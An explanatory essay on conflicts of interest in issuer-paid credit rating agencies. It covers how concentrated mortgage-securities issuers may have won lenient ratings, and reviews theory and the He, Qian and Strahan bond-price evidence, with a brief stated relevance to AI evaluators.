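# Large issuers and client concentration in credit rating agencies, and what they imply for AI evaluators

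## How rating agencies are paid and how few issuers brought the mortgage business

A credit rating agency sells opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The three largest are Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. They give their opinions as letter grades, from AAA at the top down through BBB and B. Pension fund managers who must limit their risk look for high grades, and regulators use the grades to set how much capital banks and insurers must hold. The seller of the debt usually pays for the grade, rather than the investor who relies on it, and the seller also chooses which agencies to hire.

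Critics have long suspected that rating agencies give more generous ratings to clients who bring them a lot of business. This suspicion grew after 2007, when highly rated securities backed by American home loans fell steeply in price. A few firms had sold most of those securities during the boom of 2004–2006, so economists have studied that market to test whether the biggest clients received better ratings than their securities deserved. The answer also matters for outside organisations that test AI models, because they often depend on a handful of developers for fees, access to the models, or both.

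### From a pool of mortgages to rated tranches

A mortgage-backed security starts as a pool of home loans. The issuer, the firm that creates the security, places the loans in a legal vehicle that exists only for that deal and sells investors claims on the borrowers' payments. An arranger, the bank that structures and underwrites the deal, helps sell it. Sometimes the issuer and arranger are the same firm. The claims come in tranches, slices of the deal that bear losses in a set order.

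*Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2011), the central study of large issuers in this market, illustrates the structure with a $100 million deal, of which $80 million is rated AAA, $10 million BBB and $10 million B. The lowest-rated tranche absorbs losses first. If borrower defaults cost the pool $15 million, holders of the B tranche lose everything, BBB holders lose half their money, and AAA holders lose nothing. The AAA tranche loses money only if losses exceed $20 million. The AAA share of this deal, the fraction of its value rated AAA, is 80%.

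Now suppose that an agency accepts a thinner cushion under the same loans and lets the issuer sell $90 million as AAA, $6 million as BBB and $4 million as B. At invented but plausible prices, AAA investors want 0.3 percentage points a year above a benchmark rate, BBB investors 1.5 points and B investors 4 points. The first structure then costs the issuer $790,000 a year above the benchmark, and the second costs $520,000. The tranches in He and colleagues' sample had an average expected life of 5.6 years, over which the issuer would save about $1.5 million. The loans are as risky as before, and if the pool loses the same $15 million, investors in the two lower tranches lose their full $10 million and the AAA holders lose $5 million.

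The saving depends on investors trusting the ratings. If they suspect that a rating is generous, they will ask for a higher yield, so He and colleagues use bond prices to test whether agencies did favours for issuers.

Real deals had a larger share of AAA debt than the textbook example. Across 5,548 deals from 2000 to 2006, an average of 89% of the rated value was AAA, and the median was 94%. These figures exclude unrated slices that a sponsor might keep, so the cushion below the AAA tranches was sometimes thicker than they suggest. A typical deal had about 15 tranches. Only one in a hundred corporate bonds is AAA, so securitisation could supply top-rated debt in quantities that companies could not. Demand was strong from banks and insurers that had to meet capital rules, money market funds that wanted safe collateral, and the government-sponsored mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie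 Mac.

A high AAA share proves nothing by itself, since good loans justify one. But a mortgage pool is much harder for an outsider to check than a corporate bond, where the risk lies in one company that any analyst can study. The buyer has to judge the loans, the order of payments and the size of the cushion against losses together, and many buyers relied on the rating instead.

### Who pays the agency, and when

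Until 1970 the agencies rated issuers for free and sold their publications to investors. According to *Credit Rating Agencies* (Langohr 2010), a book extract circulated to the OECD's competition committee, subscribers could easily copy the publications, which kept revenue low. Then the railroad company Penn Central defaulted on $82 million of short-term debt in the recession of 1970. Investors stopped renewing loans even to sound companies, which then became willing to pay for a rating that would set them apart. By 1987 nearly 80% of S&P's revenue came from issuers.

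The issuer-pays arrangement, in which the rated party pays the agency, has an economic logic. An investor who buys a rating cannot keep the information private, because trading on it moves the public price. An investor also does not badly need a rating on any particular bond, because there are hundreds of others to choose from. An issuer has only its own bond to sell, so it will pay for a rating, which investors can read for free once the agency publishes it.

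The price of a corporate bond rating is fairly transparent. The up-front fee is usually 4 or 5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) of the amount borrowed, or $80,000 to $100,000 on a $200 million bond. Moody's European fee schedule for 2007 set 4.5 basis points on the first €500 million and 3 on anything above it, with a cap of €372,000, reached at just under €1 billion. Frequent issuers could pay less. Langohr describes negotiated rates for companies that sold rated securities more than five or six times a year, and an S&P programme under which such companies might pay a flat yearly fee. In its 2008 fee disclosure, quoted by He and colleagues, S&P offered to consider "alternative fee arrangements for large volume issuers".

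Nobody outside the agencies has a comparable picture of fees for mortgage deals. Big mortgage issuers would naturally have got discounts too, according to He and colleagues, but the evidence they cite comes from corporate bonds. Langohr notes that structured finance (securities built from pools of debt) had no simple public price rule, and believes that this helped to loosen standards inside the agencies. On this reasoning, a posted price keeps the analyst's work separate from bargaining over fees, while a negotiable fee may make the service negotiable too.

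In structured finance, the timing of the payment mattered at least as much as its size. An issuer could show a planned deal to several agencies, collect their preliminary opinions and then decide whose rating to buy. An agency normally earned its fee only if the issuer took the rating and published it, so an agency with a strict view could do much of the analysis and then lose the fee to a rival. The issuer did not have to disclose which agencies it had asked. These arrangements made it possible for issuers to engage in rating shopping, the practice of seeking several opinions and buying only the favourable ones.

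Issuers could easily leave an agency out. Of the tranches that He and colleagues studied, 19% had one rating, 66% had two and only 14% had ratings from all three big agencies. Many issuers may have planned on only two ratings, so a missing rating doesn't necessarily mean the issuer rejected an agency's opinion. Still, at least one of the three agencies earned nothing on most tranches.

A company with ordinary bonds is less able to play the agencies off against each other. Its managers have already explained the business to one or two agencies and shared confidential information with them, and they would have to start again with a new one. In mature markets, investors expect two ratings, and a missing one looks like bad news. Corporate treasurers told Langohr's interviewers that they had little room to bargain, and in a 2004 survey 52% of finance professionals reported that the cost of ratings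 had risen by at least 11% in three years. Each mortgage deal, by contrast, uses a new legal vehicle, so every rating is close to a first rating and the issuer loses little by switching agencies.

### Ten firms and most of the deals

There were also few firms that could threaten to switch agencies. He and colleagues ranked the issuers of private mortgage-backed securities, which the government-sponsored companies don't back, by the number of deals each issuer sold in a year.

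| Year | Largest issuer | Share of all deals sold by the ten largest issuers |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | General Motors | 55.4% |
| 2001 | General Motors | 68.1% |
| 2002 | General Motors | 66.6% |
| 2003 | General Motors | 64.3% |
| 2004 | Countrywide | 60.1% |
| 2005 | Countrywide | 59.2% |
| 2006 | Countrywide | 59.5% |

General Motors is on the list because of its finance arm, GMAC. General Motors, the mortgage lender Countrywide and the investment bank Lehman Brothers were in the top ten in all seven years. An agency that disappointed one of them in 2002 could expect that company to have more deals to award in 2003.

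The top ten issuers' share of the market peaked in 2001 and was lower throughout the boom, so rising concentration cannot explain any increase in the favour large issuers received in 2004–2006. The amount of business did grow. Lenders made $65 billion of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with weak credit) in the late 1990s and more than $600 billion in 2006.

Arrangers were a small group as well. After the crash, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, examined the agencies and found shortcomings in the rating process at every firm they examined. The SEC's *Summary Report of Issues Identified in the Commission Staff's Examinations of Select Credit Rating Agencies* (2008) also gives counts of arrangers, including those for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which pool tranches of existing securities and slice them again. According to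 CFO magazine's coverage of the report, 26 arrangers underwrote the 368 mortgage-based CDOs counted, and 11 of them handled 92% of the deals and 80% of the dollar volume. The 12 largest CDO underwriters were all among the 13 largest underwriters of mortgage securities. A bank unhappy with an agency over a mortgage deal might therefore have had CDO business to withhold too.

The largest mortgage issuers sold deals far more often than companies issue bonds. In the corporate bond market, a company counts as a frequent issuer if it issues bonds more than five or six times a year. The mortgage sample has about 1,180 deals a year for 2004–2006, and a top-ten issuer sold on average 6% of them, or about 70 a year.

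Structured finance had become the agencies' main line of business. At the peak of the market, Moody's drew 44% of its revenue from structured finance and 32% from corporate bonds, according to the company disclosure that He and colleagues report. Its profits had tripled between 2002 and 2006. Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, drawing on research by Cornaggia and colleagues, reports that structured finance was Moody's largest source of revenue over the whole period from 2000 to 2008.

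### Four ways to measure a client's weight

"Large client" can mean several things, and the studies of rating favours do not all measure the same one.

Issuer share, which He and colleagues use, is an issuer's share of all deals in the market. They count deals in the year before the one under study and report very similar results when they use dollar amounts. Shared business is the volume of securities that one issuer gives one agency to rate. Efing and Hau (2015) use this measure in *Structured debt ratings* and call it "bilateral securitization business". Client share is the fraction of a rater's revenue that comes from one client.

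Client concentration is the degree to which a rater's revenue comes from few clients. One way to measure it is to square each client's share of revenue and add up the squares for all clients. The result is 1 for a rater with a single client and near 0 for a rater with many small ones.

These measures can give opposite results. In a hypothetical market of 1,000 deals a year, each deal is worth $500 million and brings a rating fee of $100,000. Issuer A sells 100 deals and takes 20 of them to Agency X, which has annual revenue of $500 million. Issuer B sells only 10 and takes them all to Agency Y, which has annual revenue of $4 million.

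| | Issuer share | Shared business | Client share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer A at Agency X | 10% | $10 billion | 0.4% ($2 million of $500 million) |
| Issuer B at Agency Y | 1% | $5 billion | 25% ($1 million of $4 million) |

Issuer A is ten times as large in the market as Issuer B and gives its agency twice as much to rate, yet Agency X would lose very little of its income if Issuer A left. Agency Y would lose a quarter of its income if Issuer B left. Agency Y's client concentration, measured by adding up the squares of its clients' revenue shares, also depends on how the rest of its revenue is divided. If three other clients pay 25% each, the total is 0.25. If 75 other clients pay 1% each, it is only 0.07, although Issuer B still provides a quarter of the agency's income.

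The real agencies were closer to Agency X. If Moody's had earned all its structured finance fees, which were 44% of its revenue, from mortgage issuers in proportion to their deals, an average top-ten issuer with 6% of the market would have supplied about 2.6% of Moody's revenue. The true figure could be much lower because of discounts, or much higher because of fees for rating CDOs and the issuer's own corporate bonds. Even so, it seems unlikely that losing any one client would have endangered Moody's.

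The European Commission's *Study on the State of the Credit Rating Market* (2016) found the rating business highly concentrated, which means issuers have few agencies to choose from. This tends to give an agency more bargaining power with its clients, while client concentration reduces that power. The mortgage market had both kinds of concentration, with three main agencies and ten main issuers.

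Outsiders can rarely calculate client share, which seems the natural measure of what an agency stands to lose, because the agencies treat their arrangements with frequent issuers as proprietary. Researchers have mostly had to count deals and volumes instead. Issuer share, however, reflects the business an agency could still win, which client share misses. In the invented market, Issuer A takes 80 deals a year elsewhere, worth $8 million in fees, and Agency X may well give a more favorable rating to try to win them.

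## Theory: when a large client can move a rating

A generous rating may win an agency more business, but the agency may also lose business if investors find out. Rating agencies have long cited the second effect in their own defence. In *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (2013), Bouvard and Levy quote Thomas McGuire, a former executive vice-president of Moody's, as saying that "what's driving us is primarily the issue of preserving our track record". They also quote Mark Froeba, another former Moody's executive, who described a deliberate effort to make the firm's culture "business-friendly". Economists have tried to work out when one motive outweighs the other.

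### What the agency gains and risks

Suppose a large client wants 90% of a deal rated AAA, and the agency's analysts think the loans support only 80%. If the agency refuses, the client may take this deal and later ones to a rival. But it may stay if the rivals are just as strict or if investors want this agency's rating in particular.

If the agency agrees, it keeps the client, but the loans may perform badly, and investors or regulators may trace the losses to the generous rating. Investors would then trust the agency's ratings less, and other issuers would have less reason to pay for them.

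A simple condition captures this choice. It is a simplification for illustration and doesn't come from any published model. Let s be the client's share of the agency's revenue, and let d be the chance that the client leaves if the agency refuses. Let q be the chance that a favour comes to light, and k the share of all its business that the agency would then lose. Refusing costs the agency d × s of its business on average, and agreeing costs it q × k. The agency gives in if

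d × s > q × k.

Suppose the client has a 50% chance of leaving if the agency refuses the favour, the favour has a 5% chance of coming to light, and exposure would cost the agency 60% of its revenue. Agreeing then costs the agency an average of 3% of revenue (0.05 × 0.6), and refusing costs an average of half the client's share, so the two are equal when the client supplies 6% of revenue. The agency would refuse a client that supplies 1%, because refusing costs only 0.5% on average, but would agree for one that supplies 20%, because refusing costs 10%.

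On these numbers, the big mortgage issuers look too small to move a rating at Moody's. By the rough estimate above, an average top-ten issuer supplied about 2.6% of Moody's revenue, well under the 6% threshold. But the threshold depends heavily on the chance of exposure:

| Chance that a favour comes to light (q) | Client share above which the agency gives in |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12% |
| 5% | 6% |
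| 2% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 1.2% |

If the chance of exposure falls to 2%, the average top-ten issuer can just get its favour.

A boom lowers this chance because few borrowers default while house prices rise, so even a tranche with too thin a cushion pays its investors in full. This is one reason agencies become more lenient in good times in the models by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro and by Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, on which He and colleagues draw. Efing and Hau reason that complexity has a similar effect, because investors and regulators find it harder to spot a favour in a complicated deal. They add that such a deal is expensive for the agency to analyse properly, which makes it tempting to publish a favourable rating and save the effort.

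If nobody can ever check a rating, the threshold is zero and any client that might leave gets its favour. Elamin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, reaches a comparable result with a formal model of an agency that issues ratings repeatedly. If investors can never verify the ratings, there is no equilibrium in which the agency reveals what it knows. If they can verify a rating with some probability, however small, honest rating is possible if the agency is patient enough. Elamin uses this difference to explain why ratings worked for bonds and failed in structured finance.

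The threshold depends on how patient managers are, because the client leaves now, while exposure may come years later. If managers give business lost in the future half the weight of business lost today, the threshold falls from 6% to 3%. Exposure is also likely to come in a slump, when there are fewer deals to lose.

The condition treats each client separately, so it may understate the pressure on an agency, because clients that are each too small to move a rating can do so together. Suppose ten issuers, each with 2.6% of revenue, all ask for a favour. Refusing all ten costs the agency 13% of its revenue on average. If each favour has a separate 5% chance of coming to light, the chance that at least one does is 40%. Agreeing then costs 24% of revenue on average, and the agency should refuse. But ratings of mortgage deals tend to fail together, since a fall in house prices hurts every pool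 of loans. If one event with a 5% chance would expose all ten favours, agreeing costs at most 5% of revenue on average, even if exposure destroys the agency, which is less than the cost of refusing.

### Why a rater with many clients has more to lose

The best-known argument that large raters resist pressure comes from auditing, where accounting firms check the books of the companies that pay them. An auditor that already knows a company's business can do next year's audit more cheaply than a newcomer, so it earns a profit for as long as it keeps the client. That profit gives the client some power over the auditor. DeAngelo (1981), in *Auditor size and audit quality*, accepted this but pointed out that the auditor also earns such profits from its other clients, and could lose them if it were caught helping one client cheat. An auditor with many clients has more of these profits to lose, so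 it should be more independent.

The two invented agencies from the earlier example illustrate the argument. Agency Y has revenue of $4 million, of which Issuer B pays $1 million. With the original numbers, refusing Issuer B costs Agency Y $500,000 on average and agreeing costs it $120,000, so it agrees. Agency X has revenue of $500 million, of which Issuer A pays $2 million. Refusing Issuer A costs Agency X $1 million on average and agreeing costs it $15 million, so it refuses, even though Issuer A pays twice as much as Issuer B.

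However, Agency X may also hope to win the $8 million in fees that Issuer A pays to other agencies. If a favour would raise its chance of doing so by 50 percentage points, the favour is worth $5 million to the agency in total, which is still less than $15 million. But in a boom, with a 1% chance of exposure, agreeing costs only $3 million on average, so Agency X grants the favour. Without the prospect of new business, it would refuse even in a boom.

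DeAngelo's argument also assumes that other clients would leave after a scandal. But there are only three big rating agencies, and regulations make issuers need ratings, so clients may have no alternative, especially if all three agencies have made the same mistake. If exposure would cost an agency 10% of its business instead of 60%, the threshold falls from 6% to 1%.

A client's influence may also depend on who decides the rating. An agency may have hundreds of clients, but a manager with ten equal accounts relies on each for a tenth of their business. The manager may also have changed jobs by the time anyone discovers a favour to a client. The relevant measure could then be the client's share of the manager's business rather than of the agency's, and a large agency would behave more like a collection of small ones.

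### A second reputation among issuers

A repeat issuer can affect an agency by taking its business elsewhere, but also by learning what the agency is like to deal with. *Repeated Interaction and Rating Inflation* (Frenkel, 2015) models an agency that has a public reputation among investors for credibility, which gives its ratings their value, and a private reputation among issuers for leniency, which brings in business. Frenkel shows that in markets with few issuers, an agency may inflate ratings to have both reputations.

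An agency can be known to issuers as lenient and still be credible to investors because the two groups see different things. An issuer knows more about its loans than investors do, so it can recognise a lenient rating as soon as it arrives. Investors see only the rating and, perhaps years later, whether the security paid. Weak securities often do pay, and investors then can't tell them from sound ones.

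An agency's reputation with an issuer can become very different from its reputation with investors. In an invented example, nine deals in ten are sound and always repay, while the tenth is weak and has a 10% chance of default. A strict agency gives its top grade only to the sound deals, and a lenient one gives it to every deal. At first, both the issuer and the investors think there is a 30% chance that the agency is lenient. The agency then gives a top grade to a weak deal. The issuer knows that the deal is weak, so it becomes certain that the agency is lenient. Investors don't know that the deal is weak. If it repays, they see only a top-rated security that repaid, and their estimate of the chance that the agency is lenient rises from 30% to about 32%. They would become certain only if the deal defaulted.

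The private reputation benefits the agency only if the issuer comes back. Bouvard and Levy point to this feature of Frenkel's model, in which an issuer learns about the agency privately through repeated deals. In a market of 1,000 deals a year, if ten issuers bring 100 deals each, a lenient rating on one deal impresses a client with many more to award. If 1,000 issuers bring one deal each, the issuer that received the lenient rating may never return, and the next one has seen only what investors have seen. The agency can't advertise its leniency to new issuers, because investors would hear about it too. It therefore has little reason to be lenient in this second market, where it would run the same risk of exposure for almost no reward.

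Frenkel uses this to explain why rating inflation appeared particularly in mortgage-backed securities and CDOs, where the same few issuers sought ratings repeatedly.

A bank that arranges deals for several small issuers sees the loans behind each deal and the rating it gets, so the bank could learn which agency is lenient and steer its clients there. A small issuer with a large arranger might therefore receive the same favours as a large issuer, and a comparison of large and small issuers would not detect those favours.

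An inflated rating is worth less to the issuer if investors suspect it, but it may still have some value. Capital rules depend on the letter grade, so a bank or insurer can benefit from holding an AAA-rated asset even if it doesn't fully believe the rating. Efing and Hau cite models in which these regulatory benefits keep inflated ratings in demand, and others in which many investors simply trust the grade.

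### Leniency without large clients

Agencies may have reasons to be lenient even if no client is large. In Bouvard and Levy's model, a certifier has a single reputation, visible to everyone. Sellers of good products want an accurate certifier so that buyers believe the certificate, while sellers of bad products want one that buyers still trust but that might miss their products' faults. Suppose a certificate costs a seller $20 and a fully trusted product sells for $100. The seller of a bad product with a 5% chance of passing can expect at most $5 and won't apply. If the chance of passing is 40% and the price is $70 because buyers are less sure, the seller can expect $28 and will apply.

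The certifier therefore earns most when its reputation is good but not too good. If buyers and sellers think it is very accurate, it has a reason to become less careful to attract weaker sellers. In this model the certifier is paid in advance, whatever the result, so its only motive for leniency is future business. In 2008 the three main agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge for ratings up front. On this reasoning, the agreement removed the immediate reward for a favourable rating but not the agencies' wish to attract future clients.

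Ratings that were too generous overall are therefore weak evidence that large clients had special power. Evidence of that has to come from differences between clients. Efing and Hau say they look for relative favours, and they don't assume that issuers with weaker ties to an agency received accurate ratings.

### What weakens the client's threat

A client's threat to leave an agency works only if the client can do without that agency's rating. If investors insist on ratings from all three agencies, an issuer can't drop any of them. In the simple condition, lowering the chance of leaving from 50% to 10% raises the threshold from 6% of the agency's revenue to 30%, which very few clients of a large agency could reach. If investors want only two ratings, the number most mortgage tranches had, the issuer can leave one agency out, and all three agencies know it.

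Leaving an agency out cost issuers money. He and colleagues find that, among tranches rated below AAA, yields were about 4% higher for those with two ratings than for those with three, and about 9% higher for those with one. They interpret the difference as compensation investors demanded because they suspected the issuer had hidden a worse opinion. But tranches below AAA made up only about a tenth of an average deal by rated value, so a large issuer could perhaps bear the cost.

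An agency can also protect itself a little through its contract. According to an SEC report quoted by Efing and Hau, agencies sometimes received a break-up fee for analysing a deal when the issuer didn't take the rating. The fee reduces the loss on that deal but doesn't cover the loss of the client's future deals.

Requiring more ratings could also make agencies less accurate. Bouvard and Levy compare a market in which each seller can use only one certifier with a market in which sellers can use two. When sellers can use only one, good sellers choose the more accurate certifier and bad sellers follow them, so competition encourages accuracy. If sellers can use two and a second certificate is cheap enough, every seller who applies goes to both, so the certifiers no longer compete for customers. Since two careful certifiers would scare off the weaker sellers, each has a reason to be less accurate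 than if it were alone. A rule that investors must see several ratings could therefore free agencies from the threats of large clients but make them less careful with everyone. The model has no large clients, so it doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

### What the data should show

If large clients can move ratings, researchers should find the following patterns. Each has at least one other possible cause.

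1. Favours rise with issuer share. An issuer with more of the market has more business to offer or withhold. But large issuers may also have better loans or more skill in putting deals together, and would then deserve their better ratings.

2. Favours rise with shared business. This follows most directly from Frenkel, because an issuer learns about an agency by dealing with it. An issuer that gives S&P more work than Fitch should get better ratings from S&P. If DeAngelo is right, the same volume of work should also buy more at a smaller agency. The cause could run the other way, however, if issuers give more work to agencies that already view their kind of deal favourably.

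3. Favours are larger in booms. Exposure is less likely then, and there are more fees to win. Agencies may relax their standards for everybody in a boom, so the test is whether the gap between large and small clients widens.

4. Favours are larger for complex deals. Outsiders find these harder to check. But honest agencies also disagree more about complex deals, which, as He and colleagues note, gives issuers more to gain from shopping for the best rating. Small issuers can shop as well, so here too the gap between large and small clients is more informative than the general level of ratings.

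## What bond prices show: the study by He, Qian and Strahan

Investors who suspect that an agency favoured a large issuer should demand a higher yield spread (the extra interest a security pays over a benchmark) on that issuer's tranches than on equally rated tranches from small issuers. By looking for this difference, He, Qian and Strahan could rely on the judgement of investors with money at stake instead of assessing every pool of mortgages themselves.

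A higher spread shows only that investors were suspicious, and they may have been wrong. So He, Qian and Strahan also looked at what happened before and after the sale. Before the sale, an agency decides how much of a deal can be AAA, so a favoured issuer should get a larger AAA share. After the sale, an overrated tranche should lose more of its value once borrowers start to default. The study appeared in the *Journal of Finance* in 2012, and the July 2011 working paper gives detailed figures for all three tests.

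### The sample and the measure of the boom

The sample covers private American mortgage securities from 2000 to 2006. He, Qian and Strahan took the list of deals from a commercial database and collected ratings, interest rates and prices by hand from Bloomberg. They left out 2007 because the market was already breaking down early that year, but they report similar results when they include it.

Each test uses a different part of the sample. The comparison of AAA shares uses 5,548 deals. Spreads are available for 65,895 tranches, about two-thirds of which have enough other data to be included in the main calculations. Only 9,299 tranches have a price history, because Bloomberg provides one mainly for larger deals.

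For a tranche with a floating interest rate, the spread is the fixed mark-up over a reference rate such as LIBOR, a rate at which banks lend to each other. For other tranches, it is the starting interest rate minus the yield on a US Treasury bond of similar length. This method works only if investors paid about face value for the tranche, which they nearly always did, according to *Sponsor Risk and the Performance of Asset-backed Securities* (Faltin-Traeger, Johnson and Mayer, 2011). In that paper's own large sample, 95% of the tranches with a known issue price were issued at more than 99.8% of face value.

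He and colleagues combine the previous year's issuer share with a measure of the boom called HOT, which is one year's issuance as a fraction of all issuance from 2000 to 2006. HOT was 5% in 2000 and 25% in 2006. The central equation is

ln(spread) = a × issuer share + b × issuer share × HOT + controls.

The coefficient b measures how much the effect of size grows as the market heats up. For an issuer with 10% of the market, the difference from a very small issuer is 0.1 × (a + b × HOT). The controls include the tranche's rating, size and expected life, the states where the borrowers live, and the issuer's own credit rating. Each year also has its own baseline, which removes anything that raised or lowered all spreads that year. The equations for AAA share and price changes have the same form.

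He, Qian and Strahan run every test with and without issuer fixed effects, a statistical control that removes everything constant about an issuer. Tests without this control compare Countrywide with small lenders, while tests with it compare years when Countrywide's market share was high with years when it was lower. The control prevents a permanent feature of Countrywide from looking like an effect of its size, but it also discards much of the evidence, because the biggest issuers were big in every year.

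### A small difference in AAA shares

In 2000, just over 96% of the median deal was rated AAA for both large and small issuers. Both shares fell as the market grew, but the small issuers' share fell further, and by 2006 the gap was about 10 percentage points. In an earlier short paper, *Credit Ratings and the Evolution of the Mortgage-Backed Securities Market*, He, Qian and Strahan (2010) treated this gap as a sign that agencies favoured large issuers, defined as the top 10% of issuers by market share in a given year.

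The averages in the longer working paper are less striking. In 2004–2006 the mean AAA share was 88.1% for large issuers and 85.7% for small ones, a gap of about 2.5 points. In 2000–2003 the gap was already 1.9 points, so on average it hardly grew during the boom.

After adjusting for differences between deals, He, Qian and Strahan estimate that the share of a deal rated AAA was 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher for an issuer with 10% of the market than for a very small issuer. On an average deal, 2 points would cut the cushion beneath the AAA debt from about 11% of the deal to 9%. The link between this gap and the boom is weak, and it disappears when they control for the issuer's own credit rating. The effect of size also disappears when they add issuer fixed effects, which compare each issuer only with itself over time.

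He, Qian and Strahan give two reasons why a real favour might not show up here. One is that fixed effects remove too much of the variation in issuer size. The other is that large issuers may have put worse loans into their deals because they expected lenient ratings. Suppose a small issuer's loans justify an AAA share of 88% and a large issuer's justify only 85%. If the agency allows both 88%, the large issuer has received a favour of 3 percentage points, but the two deals have the same AAA share.

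This explanation is plausible, but it could account for almost any failure to find a difference. He, Qian and Strahan call the test suggestive rather than definitive, and they base their argument mainly on prices.

### What investors charged at issue

Without any controls, the median spread was on average about 18 basis points higher on large issuers' tranches than on small issuers' tranches. The gap was widest in 2004, at more than 37 basis points. These figures mix safe and risky tranches, so He, Qian and Strahan analyse AAA tranches separately from the rest.

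For AAA tranches without issuer fixed effects, they estimate that a is −1.23 and b is 9.8987. An issuer with 10% of the market, such as Countrywide or General Motors, differed from a very small issuer in 2006 by

−1.23 × 0.1 + 9.8987 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.1245.

Because the equation uses the logarithm of the spread, this means a spread about 12.5% higher. With the HOT value for 2000, the result is

−1.23 × 0.1 + 9.8987 × 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.0735,

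so the large issuer paid about 7% less than the small one. On these estimates the premium appears only in years with more than about 12% of the period's issuance.

He and colleagues translate the 2006 premium into 19 basis points, using the average spread of 147 basis points on all tranches, including the riskiest. AAA tranches normally pay less than that, so their premium was probably smaller in basis points. On a spread of 80 basis points, for example, a 12.5% premium is 10 basis points. A market share of 10% is also unusually high. For an average top-ten issuer, with 6% of the market, the same estimates give a premium of about 7.5%.

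The calculation can be repeated for tranches below AAA and with issuer fixed effects:

| Spread of an issuer with 10% of the market, compared with a very small issuer | HOT = 5% (2000) | HOT = 25% (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | −7% | +12% |
| AAA, with issuer fixed effects | +5% | +10% |
| Below AAA | −6% | +9% |
| Below AAA, with issuer fixed effects | +6% | +17% |

The working paper prints 9.8% for tranches below AAA in 2006, but its own coefficients give 9.3%.

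Large issuers paid more in 2006 on all four estimates, but the estimates for 2000 are less consistent. The premium is absent outside the boom when fixed effects are left out. When they are included, large issuers seem to have paid about 5% more even in 2000, although that estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero. He, Qian and Strahan conclude that there was no significant difference outside the boom. It would be safer to conclude that the premium grew during the boom, since the estimates show this with and without fixed effects.

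Even the growth is less certain for AAA tranches than for lower-rated ones. In the strictest version, He and colleagues use fixed effects and also let the price of a thin cushion vary with the boom. The 2006 premium on AAA tranches then falls to about 6%, and the link between issuer size and the boom is no longer statistically significant. Below AAA, the link stays strong in every version.

All these significance tests probably understate the uncertainty, because HOT has only seven values, one for each year. He and colleagues allow for similarities among tranches from the same year, but the usual method for doing so needs many more than seven years to be reliable.

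### How far prices fell

Investors who asked for more interest on large issuers' tranches had good reason to. By April 2009, the median price of tranches from 2004–2006 had fallen 54% for large issuers and 37% for small ones. In the earlier short paper, the gap for AAA tranches alone is 15 points.

These gaps shrink after adjusting for differences between tranches. The figures below compare an issuer that has 10% of the market to a very small one. A negative number means the large issuer's tranches did worse.

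| Difference in price change to April 2009, in percentage points | Issued when HOT was 5% (2000) | Issued when HOT was 25% (2006) |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0 | −10 |
| AAA, with issuer fixed effects | +1 | −2 |
| Below AAA | +7 | −11 |
| Below AAA, with issuer fixed effects | 0 | −19 |

With fixed effects, the difference for AAA tranches is 2 points, which is well within the range of chance, while the difference below AAA gets bigger. Fixed effects may again be removing too much, but that would not easily explain why they leave such a strong result for the lower tranches. Large issuers' AAA tranches may have performed poorly more because of who the issuers were than because of how large they were at the time.

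April 2009 was also an unusual time to measure value because the financial system was in crisis. Bloomberg's prices were the mid-points of dealers' quotes, so they reflected fear and a lack of buyers as well as expected losses. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) tracked what private mortgage securities paid through 2013. They found that AAA securities had lost an average of only 2.3% by then, and they describe the misrating of these securities as modest.

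A panic that hit large and small issuers equally would cancel out in the comparison between them. But a 10-point gap in prices in April 2009 was not the same as a 10-point gap in eventual losses. Part of the gap may also reflect a panic that hit large issuers harder, since the six largest issuers of 2006 all failed in the crisis.

### Did large issuers simply shop harder?

Rating shopping can inflate ratings even when no agency favours the issuer, because an issuer can get several honest opinions and publish only the most optimistic. Large issuers may be better at this because they deal with the agencies often and can learn how each one assigns ratings.

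The ratings partly fit this explanation. During the boom, 22% of large issuers' tranches had a single rating, compared with 15% of small issuers'. Large issuers got all three ratings for 12% of their tranches, compared with 22% for small issuers. When a tranche had more than one rating, the agencies disagreed 14% of the time for large issuers and 21% for small ones. He, Qian and Strahan take these differences as a sign that large issuers shopped for ratings more aggressively.

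The timing fits less well, because large issuers already had more single ratings before the boom, when 22% of their tranches had only one rating, compared with 17% for small issuers. That gap widened by only about a percentage point in the boom, while the yield premium rose from zero, or close to it, to around 10%. Disagreement was about a third less common for large issuers in both periods, and the gap widened in percentage points because disagreement became more common for everyone in the boom.

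He, Qian and Strahan also tested for ratings shopping directly, by adding controls for the number of ratings and for disagreement between agencies. Both mattered to investors. Below AAA, spreads were about 10% higher when the agencies disagreed, so an issuer had a lot to gain from hiding the lower rating. But the effect of issuer size barely changed. For AAA tranches, b fell from 9.3 to 9.0, and below AAA it rose from 8.6 to 8.7.

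These controls rule out only the shopping that shows in the published ratings. An issuer that asked three agencies and published the best two opinions looks the same as one that wanted only two. An issuer could also show one agency's opinion to another and press it to match. The tranche would then have two identical ratings and seem not to have been shopped, even though the second agency had matched the first to keep the issuer's business.

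He, Qian and Strahan later found, in *Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (2016), that below AAA, tranches with one rating lost more than those with several, and that the initial yields on the single-rated tranches predicted their losses. This is good evidence that issuers shopped for ratings on the lower tranches. Among AAA tranches, however, 93% had two or three AAA ratings. The three economists think that agencies were catering to investors who could buy only tranches with more than one AAA rating. If so, single ratings can't explain much of the premium that large issuers paid on AAA debt.

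### Worse loans, and whether the agencies knew

Large issuers' deals also looked slightly riskier. During the boom, 47% of their loans came from Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada, where house prices rose and fell most sharply, compared with 45% for small issuers. Their pools were a little less spread across states, and their tranches had an average expected life of 5.4 years, against 5.0 for small issuers. He, Qian and Strahan control for these features, but not for borrowers' credit scores or the size of their loans relative to their homes' value. The yield premium may well reflect worse loans that the controls miss.

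He and colleagues agree that large issuers' loans may have been worse, but they don't regard this as an objection. An agency sees far more detail about the loans than they did, and it should require a larger cushion against losses when the loans are bad. If a large issuer's loans were worse and its tranche still got the same grade, the grade was too generous. Controlling for the AAA share and other features of the deal hardly changes the premium, which also suggests that the loans are its source.

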